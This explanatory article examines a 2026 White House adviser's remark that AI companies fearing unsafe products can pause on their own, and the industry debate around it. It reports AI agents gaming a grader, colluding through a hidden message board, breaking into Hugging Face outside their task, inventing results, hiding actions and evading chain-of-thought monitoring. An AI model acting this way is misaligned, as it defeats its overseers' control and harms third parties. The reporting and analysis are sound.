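# Michael Kratsios's call for AI companies to pause on their own if they find safety problems (September 2026)

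## Who is Michael Kratsios, and what did he say about pausing AI?

Michael Kratsios is President Donald Trump's science and technology adviser. In a television interview on Sunday 20 September 2026, he said that AI companies that believe they are building something unsafe can simply stop. He was replying to the heads of several AI companies, who had spent the month calling for slower development and for the government's help in bringing it about. Kratsios did not offer that help, and argued that companies with doubts about their own products were already free to act without being forced to.

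Kratsios spoke on *Fox News Sunday*, a weekly hour of political interviews anchored by Shannon Bream. A syndicated news story from NDTV Profit, *Microsoft AI Chief Says China Isn't Excuse To Forego Regulation*, quotes his central sentence in English. Kratsios said the administration's position was that "if you do believe that you're developing a technology that is unsafe", or if "you don't want it out in the world", then "you can just stop it".

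Two reports in other languages include more of the interview. They are *백악관 "미국 정부, AI 문제 발생했을 때 대처할 수단 있다*, from the South Korean broadcaster SBS, and *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), a summary of a Business Insider article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In both, Kratsios adds that companies do not need anybody to force them. SBS presents the remark as his response to the companies' own calls for a slower pace. None of the three accounts quotes Bream's question about pausing.

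### Kratsios and his office

Kratsios worked at the investment firm Thiel Capital before entering government. He joined the first Trump administration in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer, according to Hendrix (2025) in *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*. He later became the country's fourth chief technology officer and also served as acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering, according to the host who introduced him at an event of the Milken Institute (2025). His last job before returning to the White House was managing director of Scale AI, a company that prepares the data AI developers use to train their models. He therefore knows the industry he was addressing on Fox News from the inside, at least as a supplier.

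In Trump's second term, Kratsios is assistant to the president for science and technology and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology and to coordinate federal agencies' work in those fields. In the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2026), the journalist Julia Boorstin listed national strategy, innovation, AI, nuclear matters and space among the subjects he handles. Axios' *Kratsios says Trump AI push won't raise power bills* (2026) reported that in March 2026 he discussed who pays for the electricity data centres use, protection for writers and musicians whose work AI models draw on, and a test for flying cars.

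OSTP does not license AI models and cannot order one off the market on its own authority, but Kratsios does help write policy. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order (an instruction from the president to federal agencies) against state AI laws that he considered onerous. The order told Kratsios and David Sacks, then Trump's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, to draft recommendations to Congress for a single national standard that would override such laws. The recommendations would have no legal force unless Congress passed a law. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reported that Kratsios, appearing before a House subcommittee in January 2026, would not say what the standard would cover or when the recommendations would be ready. He told the members that American innovators need "regulatory clarity and certainty", and that Congress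 and the executive branch have to provide it together. He therefore does not oppose every federal rule on AI. He said the order was partly meant to spare start-ups from having to comply with many different states' requirements.

Other parts of the government hold the power to act against a particular model. The Commerce Department restricted access to new Anthropic models in June 2026, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also decided that one of them, Mythos, had adequate safeguards and could go back to selected companies and agencies, according to *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026). An executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI and security gave its instructions to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency.

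Outsiders still treat Kratsios as able to influence these other bodies. On 26 June, Senator Budd wrote to him and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been told to stop publishing its results (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The centre, which tests frontier models for the government, is part of the Commerce Department.

Kratsios said "our position" in his Fox News remark, so he was speaking for the administration and not only for himself. But he announced no order, rule or deadline, and no company had a new legal duty or freedom on the Monday.

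### The companies and what they build

The argument is about frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and analyse a photograph, whereas older AI systems each did one job. The frontier moves quickly, so a model that led the field a year ago may be unremarkable now.

Only a few companies train such models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes Grok and which many outlets still call xAI. 凤凰网 also counts Microsoft among the leaders. These frontier companies compete for the same customers, who tend to choose the best model, and this is one reason pausing is harder than it sounds.

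Much of the worry in September 2026 was about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). The model receives a goal and proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next action. This loop may run hundreds of times before anyone checks what has happened. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent that goes wrong may already have changed files, sent messages or entered another company's computers.

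By the time Kratsios spoke, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to the same NDTV Profit story. In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited that attack in an early September essay calling for the industry to slow down, and several of his rivals supported him.

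### A conditional remark

Kratsios's remark applies only if a company's leaders think their own product is dangerous, in which case they can pause voluntarily. He did not say that any model was unsafe, and he did not ask any company to stop.

The rest of the interview makes it fairly clear that he did not share their fears. He called the demands in Congress for guardrails on AI "fearmongering" by the president's Democratic opponents before the November midterm elections. SBS reports that he mocked the idea of Terminators walking the streets, and the idea that the government must suddenly act in the six weeks before a vote. According to 凤凰网, he found it interesting that company leaders talk about how frightened they are of where things may lead, and suggested that perhaps they wanted to pause. This reads more like a dare than a plea, inviting the companies to act on their own words or, by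 implication, to stop asking Washington to do it for them.

A headline with the words "White House urges a pause" would be misleading because it drops the condition and turns a permission into a request. The headline on the Chinese summary is closer to his tone. It translates roughly as "White House asks AI companies in return: since you think it is dangerous, why not stop yourselves?" But the article opens by describing voluntary braking as the simplest solution for worried companies, which makes the remark sound more like advice than the original English does. SBS's Korean headline instead uses his assurance, from another part of the interview, that the government has the means to respond when something goes wrong. Depending on which of these two headlines they saw, readers would think the interview was about restraint by companies or the powers of the state.

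Sacks had made much the same argument earlier in the month. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he argued that a developer that cannot control a system should not build it. He also said that he thought the concern about AI was "becoming a panic".

Electioneering explains only part of the pressure on the administration. Democrats were campaigning for AI rules, but that week's warnings had come from the heads of the largest AI companies, who were not running for office. Fear of AI may be mistaken, but Democrats had not invented it for the autumn campaign. In August, the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, had reported that more than half of its respondents were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

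Kratsios told Bream that AI safety calls for a "use case-specific, industry-specific" approach rather than general rules. Under that approach, the government would regulate AI in medicine as medicine and AI in cars as road safety, and would not regulate the underlying model. This suits products with a known purpose, but it is less clear how it would apply to a frontier model in training, which has no particular use yet, or to an agent that departs from the task its operators gave it. Kratsios also welcomed Trump's plan, announced the day before, to appoint an "AI czar", a single official in charge of AI policy. He said the effects of AI fall across many agencies and somebody has to deal with all of them.

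### Four claims

Taken together, the English and foreign-language accounts have Kratsios making four claims that are easy to run together:

- A company that believes its technology is unsafe can stop.
- It does not need anybody to force it.
- The government has enough tools to deal with dangers from AI.
- The government has used those tools before.

A company can legally stop, since no federal statute obliges OpenAI or Google to train another model or to sell the one it has. But a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose customers, staff and investors, and may end up with no say over the technology it was worried about. The executives had been describing this difficulty, and Kratsios does not address it in any of the accounts.

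Kratsios's claim that nobody needs to force a company could mean only that a willing company can pause without waiting for an order, which is hard to dispute. It could also mean that the government has no need to compel anyone. That is a much bigger claim, and it would hold only if companies could be relied on to notice when their technology is dangerous and to act on what they notice. His condition, "if you do believe", applies only to companies that are worried. It leaves out the companies for which people usually want a regulator, those that have not looked very hard for problems or have looked and drawn the wrong conclusion.

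Kratsios would presumably point to the government's tools for cases like these. According to SBS, he said that a shortage of means is not the problem, and he gave an example from the summer. He said a leading developer had released a model and the government had obtained credible evidence of cybersecurity problems with it. The government sent the company a letter, and the company took the model down until it had fixed the problems. Kratsios did not name the developer. SBS identifies the case as Anthropic's suspension of access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June, after the government wrote that users could get around the models' cyber safeguards.

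The example shows that the government has intervened, but it fits awkwardly with the advice to companies because the government, not the developer, judged that the model should come down. The two are consistent if companies are supposed to act first and the government steps in when they fail to. Kratsios did not say this explicitly, but it is probably the most charitable reading of the interview as a whole. The example is also narrow, since it involved a model already on the market and a specific security flaw that the government had evidence of. It does not show whether officials could halt the training of a model, or whether they would find out about a danger that existed only inside a company.

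Kratsios did leave the government one job that companies cannot do themselves, which is negotiating with China. Asked whether the coming summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would produce a concrete agreement on AI safety, he said the main thing to discuss with the Chinese was how to avoid shared risks. He added that this was on the agenda that same day in New York, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was meeting the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Bessent had already said that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks", as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* for Axios on 16 September. After the New York meeting, he told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Such a mechanism would let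 each government warn the other about an accident, but it would not slow anyone's AI development.

The same report notes that Trump had resisted calls for slower development on the ground that it would help China catch up. That argument is hard to reconcile with what Kratsios told the companies, because if a slowdown helps China, it does so whether a law requires it or a company chooses it. An administration that considered the argument decisive would have to discourage voluntary pauses too, but Kratsios encouraged them. Perhaps he did not expect any company to pause. Or he may have thought that one company's pause would do the country little harm as long as the others kept going, though that would not help the company that paused.

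### What exactly a company would stop

Kratsios said "stop it" without saying what "it" was. The word "pause" is ambiguous in the same way. A frontier company does several things between first planning a model and having customers use it, and can halt any one of them while the others continue.

- Training is the computation that produces the model. The company feeds vast amounts of text, code and other data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and the process adjusts the numbers inside the model until it performs better. A stop to training prevents a more capable model from coming into existence. It does nothing about the models that the company already has.
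- Testing means running a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it can break into a computer network. A company that stops testing avoids accidents during the tests, but it also gives up its best evidence on whether the model is safe.
- Internal use begins when employees put the model to work inside the company, above all on writing code and doing research. It can start long before customers hear of the model. It is also where recursive self-improvement would begin, meaning AI systems that speed up the building of their own successors.
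- Release gives outsiders access, either through the company's own servers or by publishing the model's numbers, its "weights", for anyone to download. A company can cut off access to a model on its servers, as Anthropic did in June. It cannot call back weights that people have already copied.

Kratsios's words cover most of this list. "Developing a technology that is unsafe" most naturally refers to training and the testing and internal use that go with it. Not wanting something "out in the world" refers to release. SBS also reports him as saying that companies that feel they need to slow down can simply do so. That is closer to what Amodei calls pacing, which means slowing the growth of the models' capabilities without halting training. On a generous reading, he was telling companies that they may stop or slow whatever they like.

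On a narrow reading, a company could follow Kratsios's advice by keeping a worrying model off the market, while still using it internally every day and training a larger one. That would deal with much of the problem if the fear is that criminals will use the model to write malicious software. But holding back a product launch would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and investigated the attack in August, found that the agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. They reached another company's computers from inside that test, without being released.

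Nine days after the interview, both kinds of restraint were in the news. OpenAI had said on Monday 28 September that it was delaying the release of its latest model because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". A company that delays a release still has a finished model that it can test further and perhaps use internally, whereas a model that it never trains cannot escape from a test, help to build its successor or leak. Not training a model is a far larger sacrifice, and it is much closer to what Amodei had asked the whole industry to consider.

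## Why were AI companies asking to slow down?

Anthropic raised the idea of a slowdown more than three months before Kratsios's interview. The Insider's *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ* (2026) reported that on 4 June 2026 the company published an article by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads its research arm, the Anthropic Institute. According to CNA's *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development*, they argued that the world would be better off if it were able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI development so that alignment research could catch up. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

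Their reason was recursive self-improvement. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code. The Insider also reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks had reached 76 per cent, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, Claude made the code that trains a small model about 52 times faster, whereas an experienced researcher made it about four times faster in several hours. The share of code is the weakest evidence of the three, because a company can have AI write most of its code and still rely on people to decide what to try next. Clark and Favaro acknowledged that Claude did worse without a clear goal. They did not think full recursive self-improvement had arrived or was inevitable.

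They also thought that one company stopping alone would mostly change who was in the lead. A useful pause would need several well-funded developers to agree, with rules on what would start it, what would end it and who would oversee it. Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared this to nuclear arms control and expected it to be harder, since a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic was therefore already asking for a coordinated pause in June, though it had no recent disaster to point to.

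### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of them through ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake, because the specified flaw could not be used to break in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work for METR, and the third was on contract to it from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

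OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but agents stuck on impossible exercises began looking for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents and set up a shared message board. About 1,200 agents used it over five days, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and faded the next day, when many of the agents' runs ended.

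Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers, as it had first appeared. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for data that would show them how to fool the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

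The agents' reasoning matters more to the argument about slowing down than the damage, which was small. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task, but they joined in anyway, partly because they expected the results to be useful to the whole group and partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, to get information for the others. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

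OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Nobody had given the models Hugging Face as a target, and the barriers that OpenAI had relied on did not hold. The hacking itself was not very surprising, because the models were being tested for that ability. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress also told TechCentral.ie, in *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, that researchers had essentially triggered the incident by setting about 200 impossible tasks.

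The investigation had limits too. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. There was far too much material for them to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) pointed out that this was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. Their remit also excluded the question that matters most in deciding how alarmed to be, which is whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

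One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, wrote afterwards that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is an expert's impression rather than a measurement, but she had spent those six days looking at the evidence.

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported a similar problem, saying that three versions of Claude had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error that had connected the models to the internet. Anderson Morris reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that Anthropic disclosed another case in early September. NDTV Profit reported that Google and Meta had made similar disclosures.

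Less serious incidents were already common before July. In May, METR published a count of 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by inventing results or hiding what they had done. The count drew on internal information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases vary widely in seriousness, and a human mistake made Anthropic's July cases possible. Still, they make it hard to blame the Hugging Face attack on one company's carelessness.

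### Warnings from inside the companies

OpenAI introduced a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Three days later the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay on its website saying that the industry could not safely continue at full speed for much longer. He gave two technical reasons.

The first is about how alignment training carries over to new situations. Developers reward a model for behaving well in the situations they can think of and hope it will behave well in others. Pachocki wrote that this works in the average case but can be brittle. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other values they had learned.

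His second reason is that OpenAI's main method of checking on its models is getting weaker. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the company reads these for signs of bad intentions. To keep this record accurate, OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the model for what it writes there. But newer models can do more without writing anything down, and they are better at manipulating their own reasoning. Pachocki thought researchers might be able to fix this, but he expected confidence in monitoring to become the main limit on AI progress.

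He also said the best argument he knew for going faster was that defenders will need powerful AI to protect computer systems against other AI. He accepted that need but refused to treat it as "an excuse for recklessness".

Pachocki's conclusion partly matches what Kratsios would say two weeks later. He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. But he saw these as a stopgap until outside auditors, governments or international bodies enforced shared safety standards for every developer.

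Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, was much blunter. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In posts on X quoted by Nairametrics, he said both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. He rejected the argument that a company must keep going because its competitors will, and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

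*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, then publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The percentage is a personal estimate that no experiment could confirm. His statement about the missing plan is better evidence because it concerns his own job.

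Another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, left around this time to work on independent evaluations, saying that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety" (Singh, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, 2026). More than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government for regulation (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026), and by the end of that week Anthropic's CEO would probably have found it hard to stay silent.

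### Amodei's essay

On Saturday 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that he had always thought AI dangerous as well as useful, but that two developments had convinced him that spending more on safety was no longer enough.

The first reason was speed. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building the next generation of AI. Left unchecked, AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

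The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried about a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for instructions. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, such a group might be able to take over the whole internet through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under an attacker's control. The damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

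Amodei's forecast assumes that agents' abilities keep growing quickly and that their alignment does not improve much. The second assumption is more doubtful. Pachocki wrote that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had been tightening its security since July. But he also wrote that the company was losing some of its ability to see what its models were thinking, which makes any improvement harder to confirm. The forecast is best read as a plausible bad case, and Amodei did not say it was the most likely one.

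Amodei said that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders confirm that they have done so. He said it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he expected that progress would still seem fast to most people.

Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind since 2023, when an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Musk signed it, but Amodei and Altman did not, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Amodei objected that nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them for those dangers was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or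 two of such work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside safety testers lasting access to its systems, similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once and asked governments to require it of the other companies.
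- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without the government's support, and Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver, meaning permission for competitors to coordinate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

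For the last step, Amodei described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. One level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the Cold War talks in which Washington and Moscow capped their nuclear missiles. The newspaper's columnist reasonably objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

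Amodei wanted the government to help companies slow down together and to bind those that would not join in. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him calling regulation of all US frontier companies the "most effective method of pacing" because it would cover the unwilling ones too. Kratsios's advice that worried companies can "just stop it" does not really address this plan, since Amodei had not asked for permission to stop.

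Kratsios could fairly have replied that the step Anthropic took alone was to let observers in, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not itself slow anything. The limits on speed come in the second step, which depended on other people.

### What the other companies endorsed

Several of Amodei's rivals supported him within two days, though they agreed to rather less than the headlines suggested.

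The same day, Altman wrote on X that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. He also committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, which is Amodei's first step. His post did not mention agreed limits between companies or a deal with China. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI had already paused training on GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before its release.

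Musk wrote "Dario is right". Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reported that he also reposted a message of his own from 2023 and added that he had been sounding the alarm for a long time. He did not commit SpaceXAI to anything. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, said of the essay, "The details need working through, but the direction is correct".

Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concluded that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan. Hassabis had not endorsed all of it either. All three agreed that the industry should slow down in some way, but only Altman added a promise. Their agreement still matters, because they compete fiercely and could easily have accused Amodei of exaggerating. But a government would have been wrong to read their posts as a joint request for specific rules.

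### Doubts about motive

Many people suspected that the companies were asking for a slowdown because they would profit from it. In June, according to Geo News, White House officials and others in the industry had described Anthropic's safety warnings as a way to hold back rivals.

Anthropic had a good position to protect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that it was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was beating OpenAI. A leading company loses little if its competitors slow down too. Amodei's essay gives some support to the suspicion that Anthropic was acting in its own interest, because he promises that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

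The American Conservative goes further and predicts a cartel. It argues that rules Anthropic can easily afford would crush smaller companies and might also hurt developers who publish their models for anyone to use. Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. The objection is serious for the second step in particular, where companies would agree among themselves how fast to improve their products. It is weaker against the first step, because Amodei proposed putting the outside testers inside frontier companies, and a start-up that trains no frontier models would not have to admit any.

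Anthropic had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO) of its shares on 1 June, three days before Clark and Favaro's article, and by September it was preparing the sale in earnest. A cynic could say the company was advertising its product by warning that it might take over the internet. Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but observes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that he was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Karpf also doubts the comparison with banking, because bank supervisors are backed by the threat of government penalties and Anthropic's invited evaluators would not be.

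The marketing theory does not easily explain the employees' warnings. Coxon said the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt", and he gave up his job at Anthropic just before its share sale. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for its central safety problem, a statement unlikely to appeal to investors. Companies that are raising money also do not usually want to promise slower improvement. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto chose to take Amodei at his word because one can find the weaknesses in Amodei's plan without deciding whether he is sincere.

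Kratsios blamed the election for the calls for guardrails, and some users of X suspected that Coxon's posts were part of a campaign for regulation. Five days before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. But ASCII.jp's *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ* (2026) found no independent evidence that political groups or donors had organised what Coxon did. Anthropic had also made its first request in June, five months before the vote. Someone may well have picked a convenient week in September to publish, but political timing doesn't explain when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

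The theories about motive affect how far to trust the companies' remedies, but they don't change what the agents did in July or what METR's investigators found in the records. Suspicion of the companies' motives also weakens Kratsios's case for letting them decide when to pause. If a coming share sale can distort what executives say publicly about danger, it can also distort their private decisions about whether a model is dangerous enough to stop. Karpf draws that conclusion, arguing that nobody can rely on the AI industry to rein in its own excesses.

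## Can one company afford to stop alone?

David Sacks answered Amodei's essay the next day, 13 September, a week before Kratsios went on television. Sacks had left his White House post earlier in the year but still co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In a post on X, which Townhall (2026) reproduced at length, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down. Unlike Kratsios, who later asserted only that companies could stop, Sacks gave reasons why stopping need not ruin them.

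### The case for going ahead

Sacks began by claiming that the two companies have no serious rivals except each other. He wrote that they hold a duopoly by market share, revenue growth and model capability. They had also said that their lead was widening as AI helped to build better AI. "You guys are the frontier," he told them. If he is right, no third company is close enough behind to benefit when they slow down.

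He also argued that caution makes commercial sense. Customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably or exceed their instructions, so after the Hugging Face attack it was "simply good business" to trade some power for reliability. A company whose product makes a seriously damaging cyberattack possible also faces lawsuits under product liability law, which requires makers to pay for harm caused by defective products. A careful company would therefore keep its customers and avoid lawsuits whatever its competitors did. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, similarly doubted that a company sells the most by spending billions on the biggest model.

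Anthropic's history gives this view some support. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote in November that the company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. That is his own account, but the company survived these choices. He also described how one company's caution can spread. When people join Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, so it probably works better for precautions that sacrifice little than for a long halt in training that would lose the company its lead.

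Customers can judge only the products they can use, so Sacks's point about them doesn't cover models used inside a company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own test. A company could train a dangerous model, use it internally and still sell a well-behaved one.

In his CBS News interview, Sacks said that developers who cannot make their products safe "should step aside for people who can do that". This assumes that such people exist. If nobody yet knows how to make the most capable models safe, a company that steps aside leaves the work to competitors who worry less about safety.

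### Why each company waits for the others

Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, made the opposing argument on television on 29 November. He said AI companies know they need guardrails but do not want to adopt them alone, "because then they lose the industry race", according to CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*.

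A company that pauses alone can lose customers to more capable models. It then has less revenue to spend on chips and researchers, so its next model falls further behind. Safeguards are expensive even without a pause. Altman wrote that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and monitoring have high costs, as Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reported. Musk, who had endorsed Amodei's call, did not expect research to slow but thought companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

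For this reason, Anthropic had already dropped its own pause commitment in February 2026. Older versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, set levels of capability, listed the protections each level required and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it fell short, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

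The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, which requires the most capable models. The argument has merit, but it is also convenient for a company that would rather not stop. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi thought it more honest to abandon the commitment to pause openly than to break it silently, and agreed with another commentator that Anthropic had "stopped pretending to have red lines".

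Under the policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in one situation that bears directly on Sacks's claim. It must have, or be about to have, a model that could replace its whole research staff or that roughly doubles the pace of AI progress, and it must have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The promise does not apply in a duopoly, because one close rival is enough to void it. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

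Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died. Aircraft makers also face lawsuits and lost orders when their products kill, but neither prospect was enough to make Boeing careful. The article contrasts this with the Asilomar conference of 1975, which helped keep research on new DNA techniques from getting ahead of scientists' understanding of the risks. Those scientists were rivals too, but they were not competing for a market. Karpf also thinks an unregulated race for market share and investors' cash is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

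### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows when each side is right. Two equally strong companies must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pause the training of more capable models. If both pause, each earns 3. If both continue, each earns 2, because racing is expensive and neither gets ahead. If only one pauses, it earns 0, while the other takes the market and earns 4.

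A company that continues must also subtract its expected liability, L, which is the chance that it will have to pay for serious harm multiplied by the amount. If one unit were $10 billion, a 5 per cent chance of paying $200 billion would make L equal to 1. The table shows one company's payoff.

| | The other company pauses | The other company continues |
|---|---|---|
| This company pauses | 3 | 0 |
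| This company continues | 4 − L | 2 − L |

If the other company pauses, continuing is better as long as 4 − L is more than 3, which means L below 1. If the other company continues, continuing is better as long as 2 − L is more than 0, which means L below 2. There are therefore three ranges:

- **L below 1.** Continuing is better whatever the other company does. Both continue and earn 2 − L, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by pausing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.
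- **L between 1 and 2.** Each company does best by matching the other. Both may pause or both may continue, and neither can improve on the result by changing course alone.
- **L above 2.** Pausing is better whatever the other company does. Sacks's advice is then simply correct, and nobody needs an agreement or a law.

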